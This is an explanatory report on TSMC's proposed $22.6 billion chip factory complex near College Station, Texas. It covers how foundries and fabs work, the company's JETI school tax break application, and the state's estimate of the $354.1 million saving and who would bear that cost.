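# TSMC's proposed $22.6 billion chip factory complex in Texas

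## TSMC, chip factories and the Texas proposal

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. In November 2026 its American subsidiary, TSMC Arizona Corporation, applied for lower school taxes on a possible $22.6 billion factory complex near College Station, in Brazos County, Texas. The complex would be TSMC's second site for making advanced chips in the United States, after Phoenix, and would start production in 2031. TSMC has not decided to build it. In *台積電向德州遞租稅優惠申請 擬投資7100億設新晶圓廠*, 謝 (2026) reported for Taiwan's public broadcaster that the company had told the Houston Business Journal that its plans were not final and that it had filed the papers to be open with the local community during its evaluation.

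Some of the headlines that followed are easy to misread. In *Standort in Texas*, a piece for the German site Hardwareluxx, Schilling wrote that TSMC's plans for a second American complex were becoming more concrete. The plans do now include a county, a price and a date. But a company has to describe a project when it asks for a tax agreement, and it can do so in detail without committing to the project.

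TSMC's Texas site would start production in 2031 and make 2-nanometer or more advanced chips, according to Downing's *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (2026). It would not make any chips before then, though the headline could give the impression that it would start earlier with older ones. TSMC already earns revenue from 2-nanometer wafers, as GeekRadar's *Why a Texas school district has a say* (2026) points out, and the open question is where it adds capacity.

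### Foundries and their customers

Most companies that sell advanced chips don't own factories. They design the chips and pay a foundry to manufacture them. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, and its rival AMD both work this way. TSMC also manufactures the AI accelerators (processors specialized for the arithmetic of neural networks) that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers. Apple, which uses TSMC's newest processes for its phone and laptop chips, competes with all of these companies for space on the same production lines.

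Chip designers use foundries because a fab, the factory that forms circuits on silicon wafers, costs billions of dollars to build and equip. Its machines lose value whether or not they are running, and few designers could keep them busy with their own chips alone. A foundry can do so by pooling orders from many customers.

This efficiency leaves chip designers dependent on their foundry. Engineers design an advanced chip for one foundry's process, following its rules on the minimum width and spacing of wires. Moving the design to Samsung or Intel, the other two companies offering comparable processes, means redoing much of the work. Customers therefore tend to wait when TSMC's lines are full, so a new TSMC fab, or a delay to one, matters even to companies that own no part of it.

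### Process nodes

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology. It covers the transistor design, the materials, the sequence of manufacturing steps and the rules that customers must follow. Each new node generally lets designers fit more transistors into a given area and use less energy per operation. Lower energy use matters a great deal in AI data centers, where electricity often limits how many chips an operator can run.

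Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing technology, or node, by a length, such as "2-nanometer." The number once tracked a real dimension of the transistor, but it hasn't for decades. No part of a 2-nanometer chip has to measure two nanometers, and neighboring transistors on one are tens of nanometers apart.

TSMC's names for its process nodes, from older to newer, are N4, N3, N2 and A16. N2 is the 2-nanometer process. The "A" in A16 stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometer, so the name continues the sequence in smaller units. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *22,6 milliárd dolláros gyárat tervez a TSMC Texasban* (2026), the first fab at TSMC's Phoenix site has made N4 chips at commercial scale since late 2024, the second should start on N3 in the second half of 2027, and TSMC intends the third for N2 and A16.

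TSMC has specified 2-nanometer "or more advanced" processes for Texas, so it can install whatever its customers want by 2031, when its 2-nanometer process, N2, will be several years old.

### From wafer to AI chip

Chips are made on wafers, which are polished discs of very pure silicon. The wafers used for advanced chips are 300 millimeters across. Specialist suppliers grow the silicon as a single crystal, slice it into wafers and ship them blank to the chip factory.

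The next stage is front-end manufacturing, which GeekRadar defines as forming the patterns of electronic devices on the wafer before it is cut into separate chips. Machines lay down a thin film of material and coat it with a light-sensitive layer. A lithography machine then projects a pattern onto that layer through a mask, a plate that carries the design for one level of the chip. Chemicals wash away either the exposed or the unexposed parts of the layer, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film beneath. Other machines implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. The fab repeats this cycle for each layer, building first the transistors and then the metal wiring that connects them. An advanced wafer goes through many hundreds of steps, so even a fab that is running well delivers nothing for several months after its first wafers go in.

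A finished wafer carries many copies of the same chip, or only a few dozen if the chip is a large AI processor. Technicians test each copy, because a single speck of dust or a slight misalignment can ruin one. The share of copies that work is called the yield. It tends to be low when a process is new and to rise as engineers trace the faults, which is one reason a factory can reach full output long after it opens.

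Packaging turns working chips into parts a customer can use. For a simple chip, this means cutting it from the wafer, mounting it on a base and adding external electrical connections. Most AI accelerators need advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory chips into one module, because an AI processor can do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can supply data. Stacks of fast memory, placed within millimeters of the processor and linked to it by thousands of fine connections, narrow that gap. The memory comes from other manufacturers, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

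A shortage at any of these stages delays the finished accelerator. TSMC describes one or more front-end factories in its Texas application. Processors made in Brazos County would still need packaging, there or elsewhere, and memory that TSMC does not make.

### The Texas proposal, October to December 2026

TSMC's interest in Texas was known before its application became public. On October 15 its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company was evaluating a possible collaboration with Terafab, Elon Musk's chip project in Texas, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). *台積電德州設廠細節曝！擬斥資226億美元搶攻2奈米及更先進製程 減稅成關鍵* (黃, 2026), from the Taiwanese site Newtalk, reports that Wei also told investors that month that demand from American customers had led TSMC to look beyond Arizona for new capacity, and that it had sent a team to Texas.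 This second remark bears more directly on Brazos County, because the application concerns a TSMC campus and a partnership with Musk would be a separate project.

Brazos County confirmed on November 23 that TSMC was considering a site there. The local television station KXXV reported this the same day in *TSMC eyes Brazos County for $22.6 billion semiconductor facility* (2026). County officials said they would consider local tax breaks in addition to the state program and promised a public meeting, according to 謝, who cites another local station's coverage.

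The state program is the Texas Jobs, Energy, Technology and Innovation Act, or JETI. The legislature passed it to replace Chapter 313 of the tax code, an older incentive law that expired at the end of 2022. A company that promises enough jobs and investment can apply for a ten-year reduction in the part of its school property tax that pays for a district's maintenance and operations. According to the Texas State Auditor's Office, the company first applies to the comptroller, the elected official who runs the state's tax office.

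Both 黃 and 謝 date TSMC's application to November 23, but the county announced on November 24 that the comptroller had already recommended it. A state office is unlikely to have assessed a $22.6 billion project overnight, so TSMC probably applied some time earlier and the application became public on November 23. KXXV's *Texas comptroller backs TSMC bid for state incentive* (2026), published on December 2, covers the same recommendation.

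KXXV's *TSMC seeks school tax break for proposed College Station semiconductor campus* (2026) places the site in College Station's extraterritorial jurisdiction, a belt of land outside the city limits where a Texas city has some regulatory powers. The site is also in the College Station Independent School District, which would collect school taxes on the factory. JETI therefore gives the district's elected board a vote on the tax break, and the governor must also agree. The comptroller's recommendation moves the application forward but does not grant the tax break.

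On November 25, KXXV's *Town hall set as Brazos County considers potential TSMC chip facility* (2026) announced the promised meeting, which county officials have now held. Darko (2026), in *Brazos County holds town hall on proposed $22.9B TSMC chip plant*, reported late on December 7, Texas time, that residents still had more questions than answers about the location and about what officials had negotiated in private. (Darko's figure of $22.9 billion is slightly higher than the $22.6 billion in accounts of the application.) The complaint is partly about timing, because the comptroller had already made a recommendation and the school board had scheduled a hearing before the public could question anyone in person.

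The hearing is scheduled for 5 p.m. on December 10, 2026, at 1812 Welsh Avenue in College Station. The board will consider the tax reduction, which the comptroller values at $354.1 million, and a proposal to designate about 3,232 acres as a reinvestment zone, the area where the agreement could apply. As of December 8, TSMC had not announced a decision to invest.

### What the evidence has to answer

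Approval from the board and the governor would remove an obstacle, but TSMC would still decide whether to build the complex, as GeekRadar points out. Its alternative is to buy more land in Arizona. Mencinger (2026), in *TSMC considers Texas for new $22B plant as Arizona waits in wings*, puts Arizona on the "back burner" for further expansion, but TSMC has said only that it is evaluating both states. The company may be undecided, or it may be bargaining, since it would have a weaker case for a discount if it had already committed to Texas. Even a public commitment can far exceed the investment approved so far. Taiwan's economics ministry has approved $44 billion of TSMC investment in the United States since December 2020, while the company plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona alone, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026).

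If TSMC builds the complex, its schedule would have construction start in 2027 and commercial operation begin in 2031, 黃 reports. TSMC is still an applicant, and the project does not have final approval. Comparing how long earlier American fabs took with what their owners first announced would give a better idea of how far these dates might slip.

The public cost is less certain than the comptroller's figure of $354.1 million suggests. That figure is the difference between the factory's tax bill with the agreement and its bill without it, and both calculations assume that the factory is built. If TSMC would have come to Texas anyway, the public gives up that money for nothing. If TSMC would otherwise have gone to Arizona, it would never have owed the full tax in College Station, and the district gains the reduced tax. Any county tax breaks would add to the cost, as would public spending on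 roads, water and power for the site.

The amount the complex would add to the supply of AI chips similarly depends mainly on what TSMC would do without Texas. If it would build the same fab in Arizona on the same schedule, Brazos County's choice affects where the chips are made but hardly changes how many there are. The choice matters to world supply only if Texas lets TSMC build sooner, or build more, than it otherwise would. The amount also depends on how much of the site's output is AI chips. TSMC intends the site for AI, high-performance computing and mobile chips, and has not set a share for each.

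## What the Texas application says

According to the Texas Comptroller's *Jobs, Energy, Technology and Innovation Act (JETI) Applications*, state law requires the comptroller to post every application, its map, its economic benefit statement and any later amendments. Anyone who applies under JETI therefore has to accept publication, although TSMC said it had filed its papers to be open with the local community. TSMC's application is number J0055, for the College Station school district.

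Much of the detail in the application is also there because of the rules. The Texas Comptroller's standard form requests a detailed description of the project and a legal description of the land. According to the Comptroller's *Jobs, Energy, Technology and Innovation Act (JETI) Process and Timeline*, an application is complete once it contains enough information for the office to make the findings the law requires.

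### The site and the factory

The applicant, TSMC Arizona Corporation, runs the Phoenix fabs and would be the company to sign any tax agreement.

The site covers about 3,232 acres, or roughly five square miles, southwest of College Station. Cedar News' *TSMC’s plant could reshape Brazos County’s economy and utilities* (2026) places it north of Koppe Bridge Road and west of I&GN Road, in the county's Precinct 1. Those roads give a rough idea of the location but not of where on the land a factory would stand. The site is about 1.6 times as large as TSMC's Phoenix campus, according to 黃 (2026), in *德州成晶片新重鎮 台積電馬斯克比鄰*, a report for the Taiwanese site yam News. (This is a different journalist from the 黃 who covered the application for Newtalk.)

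TSMC proposes to build "one or more" front-end fabs, with supporting facilities, on this land. The fabs would make logic chips, which do the computing in a device, using 2-nanometer or more advanced processes.

TSMC also lists a mask shop inside the fab to make photomasks, the patterned plates used in its lithography machines. The pattern on a mask is usually four times its final size, and the machine shrinks it during projection. Masks for the finest layers are patterned mirrors, because those layers need extreme-ultraviolet light, which ordinary glass would absorb.

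An advanced chip needs dozens of masks. Technicians write each one with an electron beam, which can take many hours, then inspect and repair it, because the lithography machine would copy any flaw onto each wafer it prints. A fab can't start a new design until the masks for its first layers are ready. With a mask shop on site, TSMC could make or repair masks without waiting for a shipment from Taiwan.

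The mask shop may also be weak evidence that TSMC expects to enlarge the campus, since one shop can supply several fabs. But it could equally serve the Phoenix fabs or speed up work at a single fab.

### Jobs and wages

TSMC expects the project to create 2,099 direct jobs by 2030. Newtalk reports that the county puts the average salary at $133,000, while yam News reports about $136,000 for 2028. The figures may refer to different years or different groups of employees. At the lower salary, the annual payroll for these jobs would be about $279 million.

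The complex would create few permanent jobs for its cost. TSMC would invest nearly $10.8 million for each one, because machines do most of the work in a fab and employees mainly maintain them, adjust the process and trace faults. TSMC forecasts a peak of about 18,000 construction workers in 2029, more than eight times the permanent staff. Most of these workers would leave when construction ended.

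According to the Texas Comptroller, JETI sets a minimum number of jobs, and the state can no longer waive it, as it often did under the older Chapter 313 program. The forecast of 18,000 construction workers is only an estimate of how many the project would need.

### The budget, year by year

Of the $22.6 billion, about $8.6 billion (38%) would go to buildings and other real property and about $14 billion (62%) to tools and equipment. Tools are the machines that process and inspect wafers. Downing reports that TSMC has budgeted most of the tool spending for 2030. The dates below come from 黃 at yam News.

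| Year | What TSMC plans |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Construction starts |
| 2029 | The construction workforce peaks at about 18,000 |
| 2030 | Most tool spending takes place, and direct jobs reach 2,099 |
| 2031 | Commercial operation begins |

Tools are the largest expense because a fab needs many of them and some are extremely expensive. An extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine costs roughly $200 million or more, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes them. The other manufacturing steps need their own machines, and the fab must have enough of each kind to keep wafers from waiting between steps.

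TSMC would buy the tools late partly because they need a finished building, with floors that barely vibrate, filtered air, very pure water, specialized gases and steady power. A machine that arrived in 2028 would sit in storage, losing value. Waiting also lets TSMC settle on a manufacturing process before ordering.

This schedule limits how much TSMC commits early. Even if it spent the whole building budget before buying any tools, it would have spent only 38% of the total. It could then leave the building empty for a while, or send tools ordered for Texas to a fab elsewhere. Starting construction in 2027 would therefore be evidence that TSMC intended to use the site, but weaker evidence that chip production would begin in 2031. Tool orders would be better evidence of the date, and TSMC would probably have to place some well before 2030 because makers of the most complex machines need long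 notice.

WinFuture's *TSMC-Planungen* (2026), which links to the application, gives two other totals, about $21.7 billion going into the project and $22.6 billion in total investment, without explaining the difference. The lower figure may cover only the property eligible for the tax reduction. GeekRadar notes that TSMC leaves land off its list of eligible property. However, land is unlikely to account for the whole $0.9 billion difference, since that would be about $278,000 an acre for 3,232 acres, a very high price for land outside a mid-sized Texas city.

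Darko's account of the town hall gives the other total, $22.9 billion. None of the reports on the application explains this figure, which could be a revised estimate or a mistake. It is only 1.3% above TSMC's own figure, so the difference hardly changes what the money could buy.

### How many fabs the money would buy

The $22.6 billion probably pays for one fab, although the words "one or more" and the size of the site could suggest several. Brazos County describes the application as covering a single fab at that price, according to Newtalk's 黃.

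A second Texas proposal suggests the same thing. On November 3, three weeks before Brazos County confirmed TSMC's interest, *TSMC's next US chip plant could land in Sherman* (Wang, 2026) described Texas development documents in which an unidentified manufacturer proposed to spend $45 billion on two fabs. Wang presented Sherman, a city north of Dallas, as a possible site for TSMC's next American plant. The proposed spending is $22.5 billion per fab, almost exactly the Brazos County figure.

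Another company planning a similar factory could arrive at a similar price, so the match does not prove that TSMC is the Sherman manufacturer. The published accounts of the Brazos County application name only Arizona as an alternative, but that is not evidence against TSMC being the Sherman manufacturer. A rival site in Texas would be a poor argument for a Texas tax break, since the state would get the factory either way.

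The comparison helps in counting fabs whoever the manufacturer is. If it is TSMC, the company seems to budget about $22.5 billion for a fab of this kind. If it is a competitor, two companies have separately reached nearly the same price, which would also suggest that TSMC's estimate is realistic. The match is only rough evidence, because fabs differ in process and wafer capacity, and one budget may include roads or utility works that another leaves out.

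The Newtalk and yam News reports don't give the fab's capacity in wafers per month, the usual measure of a fab's size. Its output can't be estimated from the price alone, because the same sum could pay for a large fab using an established process or a smaller one using a newer process that needs more lithography.

The extra land is most likely for expansion. The Phoenix campus, at about 2,000 acres, has one fab in production and two more on the way, so the Texas site, 1.6 times as large, could hold several. Chipmakers like to build new fabs next to existing ones so that the fabs can share engineers, suppliers and water treatment. The $22.6 billion doesn't cover additional fabs, and three more at the same price would cost about another $68 billion.

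Tesla and SpaceX put the first phase of Terafab, Elon Musk's chip project in neighboring Grimes County, at about $16.8 billion and the largest possible total, including expansion, at $119 billion, yam News reports. TSMC has not published a maximum figure for its Brazos County site, so any estimate of what the full site might cost or produce is a guess.

### The Arizona alternative

TSMC's application names Arizona as the alternative to Texas. According to Newtalk, it says the company is looking for a second American campus for advanced chips and is also considering buying more land in Arizona. The yam News report places that land near the existing campus. Choosing Texas would therefore not in itself cancel the fabs TSMC already plans in Phoenix.

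TSMC says Arizona offers an established operation, a workforce, a network of suppliers, and transport and other infrastructure. WinFuture also lists training programs. These advantages should save time as well as money. When a machine breaks down in Phoenix, the company that services it may already have engineers nearby, and TSMC can move experienced staff from one building to the next. In Brazos County, TSMC would have to build much of this from nothing.

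Local officials promoting Texas cite road links, an international airport in the region and Texas A&M University, whose main campus is in College Station, WinFuture reports. TSMC says it is also weighing power and water supplies, the availability of workers and room for long-term growth. The 3,232-acre site offers plenty of room to grow.

TSMC lists four financial measures that it uses to compare sites. Return on invested capital is yearly operating profit after tax as a share of the money tied up in the project. The payback period is the time a project takes to earn back what it cost. Net present value (NPV) adds up all the money coming in and going out, but gives less weight to later years:

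NPV = the sum, over every year t, of (money in − money out in year t) ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here r is the discount rate, the yearly return the company requires on its money. The last measure, the internal rate of return, is the value of r at which the NPV is zero.

The formula gives TSMC another reason to buy tools late. At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar spent in 2030 counts as about 75 cents in 2027. Buying all $14 billion of tools in 2030 instead of 2027 would reduce their cost in the calculation by about $3.5 billion.

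The owner of a chip factory owes property tax every year on the value of its buildings and machines, even when orders are weak. Few other factories have as much taxable property per employee. On this basis, TSMC argues that Texas would be at a clear disadvantage to Arizona without the tax reduction, Newtalk's 黃 reports.

Other accounts make a stronger claim. According to 黃 of yam News, TSMC calls the tax reduction decisive, and in WinFuture's paraphrase, the decision to bring the investment to Texas depends directly on it. A site with a tax disadvantage can still win because it has more land or better access to power. But for the tax reduction to be decisive, Arizona and Texas must be close enough on everything else for $354.1 million, about 1.6% of the planned investment, to change the result.

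TSMC may also choose neither site for now. Newtalk's 黃 reports that the company is deciding how to allocate capital as well as where to build, so the Texas project presumably competes for money with fabs in Taiwan and elsewhere. If demand for chips weakened, TSMC could put off a second American campus.

### A plan on paper

The application is good evidence of what TSMC was considering in late 2026, because the company had already chosen a tract of land, divided the cost between buildings and tools, and estimated its workforce by year. The public can compare these figures with later announcements. If TSMC asked for the same tax reduction on a much smaller project, for example, the comptroller would have to publish the amendment.

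The application is weak evidence that TSMC will build in Texas, or that it needs the JETI tax reduction to do so. According to the Texas Comptroller, applicants have to prove that JETI is a compelling factor in a competitive choice of site. A company that had privately settled on Texas would therefore have good reason to keep another site under consideration and to describe the tax reduction as essential. A company that was truly undecided would have good reason to do the same, so the application does little to show which is true of TSMC.

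Arizona may still be a serious option. TSMC already makes chips there and has suppliers nearby, regardless of what it wrote to obtain a tax reduction. Expanding in Arizona is therefore plausible, but it's unclear whether TSMC would do so if Texas charged the full tax.

The application fee is also low, at $30,000 payable to the school district, although preparing the papers and studying a site must cost much more. A company can also describe a very large project before settling on a site. In an earlier application from the same county, America's Foundry Bryan, a startup subsidiary of the California company Substrate, set out plans to invest $108 billion by 2064, nearly five times TSMC's figure, according to CoStar's *California firm seeks tax breaks to build semiconductor plant in Texas*. The company said in the same application that it had not applied for any permits for the site because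 "the site selection process is not final".

TSMC's plan is more believable than a startup's because the company already runs an advanced fab in the United States and earns enough to pay for another. The Texas application adds only the details of one project TSMC might choose. A land purchase, a construction contract or an order for lithography machines would be stronger evidence of its intentions, because each would cost TSMC money if it later went elsewhere.

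## The state's estimate of the tax break

The comptroller estimates that a JETI agreement would save TSMC $354.1 million in school operating taxes. The saving depends heavily on rules the Texas legislature wrote in 2023, a few months after it let an older, more generous program lapse.

### Why Texas replaced Chapter 313

Chapter 313 let a school district limit the value on which a new industrial project paid operating taxes. The Texas Taxpayers and Research Association, a business group, called it the state's most important economic development tool in *Understanding Chapter 313* (2021). A company normally had to promise only 25 jobs, and the district could waive that requirement, according to Site Selection Group's *Texas Economic Incentives* (2023). Companies also made supplemental payments to districts that signed agreements, so a district could gain while the state bore most of the cost.

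The legislature passed JETI in May 2023. Its sponsors argued that Texas relies so heavily on property taxes that it struggles to compete for large projects. Texas businesses paid 59.3% of state and local taxes in 2021, compared with a national average of 43.6%, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2023). Those figures came from TTARA, which had an interest in the outcome.

The House first passed a much larger tax break than the one TSMC is seeking. Its version would have capped a project's taxable value at $100 million or less, depending on the school district, for ten years. The owner of a $10 billion factory would have paid operating tax on at most 1% of its value, compared with 50% under the final law.

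JETI also bars companies from paying the district, gives the governor a veto, and excludes wind farms, solar farms and batteries. It took effect in January 2024 and expires at the end of 2033. Any later fabs on TSMC's land would probably need their own agreements before then, unless the legislature renews the law.

### What TSMC would have to promise

JETI covers all kinds of manufacturing, so a fab qualifies. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 5*, which created the program, sets job and investment minimums that rise with a county's population. In a county the size of Brazos, which had about 234,000 residents at the 2020 census, a company must create 35 permanent jobs and invest $50 million by the end of the first year of the ten-year tax reduction. TSMC would have to keep those jobs through 2044, three years after the reduction ended.

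These minimums are far below TSMC's forecast of 2,099 jobs and $22.6 billion in investment. The company could employ 98% fewer people than it predicts and still meet the jobs requirement.

TSMC is also likely to meet the wage requirement. Average pay on the project must exceed 110% of the industry average. The Texas Comptroller's *Recommendation for Approval for Limitation on Taxable Value of Property* (2026), which covers one phase of Terafab, gives the minimum as $66,668. TSMC expects to pay about twice that.

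A company reports its jobs and wages every two years. If TSMC fell short on jobs in two consecutive reports, it would owe the state twice the wage set in the agreement for each missing job. At Terafab's minimum wage, TSMC would owe about $4.7 million if it employed nobody.

Termination would cost TSMC far more, because the state would recover all the lost tax, with interest. If TSMC missed its jobs or wage target, the governor or the school district could give notice, allow the company 180 days to fix or dispute the failure, and then cancel the agreement.

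None of this would force TSMC to build. The law caps the penalty for missing jobs or wages at the tax saved, and a company that never builds saves no tax. TSMC would also need a performance bond, a guarantee that pays out if the company breaks the agreement. The comptroller set Terafab's bond at 10% of the expected saving. At the same rate, TSMC's bond would be about $35 million. TSMC could lose that money if it signed and then abandoned the site, depending on the wording of the agreement.

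### Who has to approve the agreement

The comptroller has 60 days from receiving a complete application to assess it, and must recommend it if it meets these conditions:

- The project is of an eligible type.
- Within 20 years of the start of construction, it will probably generate enough state or local tax revenue to offset the operating tax lost.
- The agreement is a compelling factor in a competitive choice of site, and without it the company would not invest in Texas.
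- If the company seeks the larger discount for a federal opportunity zone, the site is in one.

The comptroller cannot legally recommend a project without making these findings. The comptroller therefore has no general power to reject a project as a bad deal for the state.

The governor and the school board each have 30 days from receiving the comptroller's recommendation to decide whether they are willing to make an agreement. The comptroller had recommended TSMC's application by November 24, so both deadlines should fall around December 24 at the latest. The board must hold its public hearing within that period and give at least 15 days' notice.

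Even if both approve, negotiating the agreement can take up to another year. In Terafab's case, the school boards planned to vote again once the agreements were final, according to Leinfelder's Houston Chronicle report, *School districts approve $1.66 billion in tax breaks for SpaceX chipmaking plant* (2026). If the College Station board votes in favor on December 10, it may also vote again later.

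An earlier Brazos County application shows that approval may not lead to a signed deal. In September 2024, the school board in Bryan, the city next to College Station, unanimously backed a chip factory proposed by America's Foundry Texas. The comptroller had already found that the project qualified, according to WTAW's *Bryan ISD School Board Agrees To Continue Looking Into Giving Property Tax* (2024). More than two years later, the company was still not listed in the Texas Comptroller's *Current Agreements*, the official list of signed deals.

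TSMC also has a reason to sign before it builds, because the tax break covers only buildings it constructs and equipment that arrives after the date of the agreement. If negotiations ran through 2027, TSMC would have to delay its planned start or give up part of the tax break.

### How the 20-year estimate works

TSMC would pay $759.3 million in school operating taxes over 20 years without an agreement and $405.2 million with one, according to the comptroller's estimate reported by GeekRadar. The estimate covers construction from 2027 to 2031, the ten-year tax reduction from 2032 to 2041, and five more years at the full tax.

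The estimated saving is 47% of the 20-year total, even though the 50% reduction covers only ten of those years. The saving is this large because eligible property also has a taxable value of zero from the year after the agreement until the end of the year in which construction finishes. TSMC would therefore pay no operating tax on its unfinished factory, then half the usual tax for ten years.

The published totals allow a rough estimate of how much each period contributes. Let C be the full tax for the construction years, H the full tax for the ten half-tax years and F the tax for the years after that, all in millions of dollars. Ignoring the small amount of property that doesn't qualify:

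C + H + F = 759.3

C + H/2 = 354.1

GeekRadar estimates the 2042 tax at roughly $35 million. If the tax then fell 3% a year, as in the comptroller's model of Terafab, F would be about 165. The equations give the other two values.

| Period | Full tax | TSMC would pay | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction, 2027–31 | about $114 million | almost nothing | about $114 million |
| Reduced tax, 2032–41 | about $481 million | about $240 million | about $240 million |
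| Full tax, 2042–46 | about $165 million | about $165 million | none |

The 50% reduction alone would cut the 20-year tax bill by about 32%. The rest of the saving, nearly a third of the total, comes from the untaxed construction years.

This rule could make a delay less expensive for TSMC. If the company put up a building but waited to install its tools, it would owe no operating tax on the building until the factory was ready for use. If the delay ran past the planned start of the ten-year period, TSMC would have to ask to move the period, and either the governor or the school district could object.

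### One year's tax bill

The Terafab recommendation shows how the reduction works in a single year. The Anderson-Shiro school district, in Grimes County, charges 65.06 cents in operating tax per $100 of taxable value. The comptroller expects one phase of Terafab to be worth $13.473 billion in 2032, including $25 million of property that doesn't qualify for the reduction.

Without an agreement, the district would tax the full value:

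$13.473 billion × 0.6506% = $87.7 million

With an agreement, it would tax the $25 million in full and half of the remaining $13.448 billion:

($0.025 billion + $6.724 billion) × 0.6506% = $43.9 million

The company would also pay $36.9 million in tax toward the district's debt, because JETI doesn't reduce that tax. Its total school tax bill would fall by 35%, from $124.5 million to $80.8 million. TSMC's bill would depend on College Station's rates but would be calculated the same way. TSMC too would pay the debt tax on the full value of its property, and both taxes on its land.

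The reduction applies while the equipment is worth the most. The comptroller expects that phase of Terafab to be worth about a third of its 2032 value by 2042, when the owner would start paying the full operating tax. Fabs lose taxable value quickly because most of their cost is machinery.

The $354.1 million saving is also worth less to TSMC than the same amount paid upfront, because much of it would arrive in the 2030s. If TSMC's savings followed the same pattern as Terafab's, they would be worth about $190 million in 2027 at a 10% discount rate. The discounted value is a better guide to how much the tax break might affect TSMC's choice of site.

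### Who bears the lost revenue

The state would bear most of the cost because of how Texas funds its schools. A formula sets how much money each district should have, based largely on its number and mix of students. The district raises part of that amount from property tax, and the state pays the rest. If a district's basic operating tax raises more than its formula amount, the district has to give up the excess under a system Texans call recapture.

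Suppose the formula entitles a district to $150 million a year and its existing property raises $120 million. The state pays the other $30 million. A new factory that brought in $40 million would raise the local total to $160 million, so the state would pay nothing and collect the extra $10 million. If the factory paid half as much tax with the tax break, local revenue would be $140 million and the state would pay $10 million. The district has $150 million either way, but the tax break costs the state $20 million a year.

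JETI preserves this arrangement by requiring the state education agency to exclude the untaxed value when it calculates how much a district can raise. Officials in the Terafab districts relied on this when they told Leinfelder that the agreements would cost their schools nothing. They are broadly right, but Texas lets districts keep the revenue from a few cents of tax above the basic rate, and a district could lose some of that revenue.

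In the comptroller's model, one phase of Terafab pays the Anderson-Shiro district $324.5 million in debt tax over 20 years. In practice, a district with so much new property would probably cut its rate, which would pass much of the benefit to other local taxpayers.

The College Station school board will therefore vote on a tax break that would cost its own schools little and might bring them a large new taxpayer. The board's approval would be weak evidence that the agreement was worth the money to Texas. The governor, who answers to the whole state, has more reason to weigh the statewide cost and benefit.

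### What the estimate assumes

In the Terafab model, the Texas Comptroller used property values from the application and kept tax rates the same for 20 years. Actual tax bills could differ from the comptroller's figures because they will depend on the rates that districts set each year and on values set by the county's chief appraiser, who by law may not rely on the company's estimates.

TSMC's project would meet the 20-year revenue condition on school operating tax alone, because TSMC would pay $405.2 million, which is $51.1 million more than the $354.1 million it would avoid. For ten of those years, TSMC would pay half the tax and avoid the other half, adding the same amount to both totals. The difference comes from the other years, when TSMC would avoid roughly $114 million during construction and pay about $165 million in full tax from 2042 to 2046.

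That test compares tax collected with tax given up. It doesn't subtract the cost of roads or services for the factory. Because both totals are based on TSMC building the complex, the comparison can't show whether the agreement caused the investment.

A simple calculation brings in that missing question. Let p be the chance that TSMC would build in Texas without the agreement, and q the chance that it would build with one. The agreement raises expected operating tax if:

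q × $405.2 million > p × $759.3 million

The agreement would therefore pay for itself on this measure only if p is less than about 53% of q. If the agreement made the factory certain, the chance of TSMC coming anyway would have to be below about 53%. If the agreement raised the chance only to 80%, the limit would be about 43%. Counting debt taxes and the wider economic benefits would make the agreement look better, while counting the cost of public services would make it look worse. The comptroller's estimate includes the dollar figures but neither probability, though research on earlier tax breaks offers some help in estimating both.

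### How the comptroller decides that a project would leave

The comptroller's finding that TSMC would not invest in Texas without the agreement amounts to treating p as zero.

According to the Texas Comptroller's *Jobs, Energy, Technology and Innovation Act (JETI) Frequently Asked Questions*, an applicant must provide evidence of real planning for sites outside Texas. Acceptable documents include incentive offers from other states and internal comparisons of the costs at each site. Proof that a project would be unprofitable without the tax break is not enough, because such a project might have no alternative site.

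In the Terafab recommendation, the comptroller quoted the applicant as saying it had compared sites in Texas, Arizona, New Mexico and Nevada, and would probably move the project elsewhere without the limitation. The comptroller also quoted news reports about residents' objections and Musk's talks with equipment suppliers, but those passages don't describe a rival site. The supporting documents may be persuasive, but they are confidential, so the public can't check them.

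The same application described prototype work already under way in Texas. This suggests that Texas began with an advantage, though it doesn't rule out a factory in Arizona.

Samsung made a similar claim when it applied under Chapter 313 for a chip factory in Williamson County, near Austin. It said that without the tax break it "would likely locate the project in Arizona, New York or Korea," according to Community Impact's *Letter from comptroller shows state support for Samsung semiconductor facility location* (2021). All three companies had the same incentive to make this claim, but TSMC's is more believable than Terafab's because TSMC already runs a fab in Arizona.

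### What the state auditor checked

The most thorough outside review of JETI is the Texas State Auditor's Office's *An Audit Report on Selected Major Agreements* (2025). It covers the only two agreements in force by July 2025, one for a jet fuel plant and the other for an aircraft parts factory. It also assesses whether officials met their deadlines on 12 applications.

The auditors found that the comptroller's office and both school districts had followed the law. The governor's office had mostly followed it, but sent in one signed agreement 42 days late and needed a better process for checking that performance bonds were valid. It also hadn't recorded its final judgment on whether parent companies could honor their guarantees. The governor's office disputed the criticism of its records, but the auditors stood by their findings.

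The weakness in checking guarantees could matter for TSMC because a subsidiary would sign the agreement, and the state might seek payment from the parent company if the subsidiary defaulted. TSMC could easily afford the sums, but Texas would need a valid guarantee to collect them.

The auditors tested compliance with the law, and their audit is good evidence that officials were generally following JETI's procedures. They did not investigate whether the companies would have invested anyway, so the audit provides almost no evidence that JETI attracts factories. The two companies' first reports on jobs and investment were not yet due.

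The program has since grown quickly. By late November 2026, the Texas Comptroller listed 21 agreements, eight of them for Terafab. Proposed investment in the other 13 projects totaled about $18.2 billion, less than the $22.6 billion TSMC proposes to spend.

### The Terafab agreements

SpaceX's Terafab project is the closest comparison for TSMC's application, since both companies want to build advanced chip factories near College Station and both sought tax breaks through JETI. On July 14, 2026, the Anderson-Shiro and Iola school boards approved an estimated $1.66 billion in tax breaks for Terafab. Leinfelder reports that SpaceX wants the chips for its internet satellites and for data centers in space.

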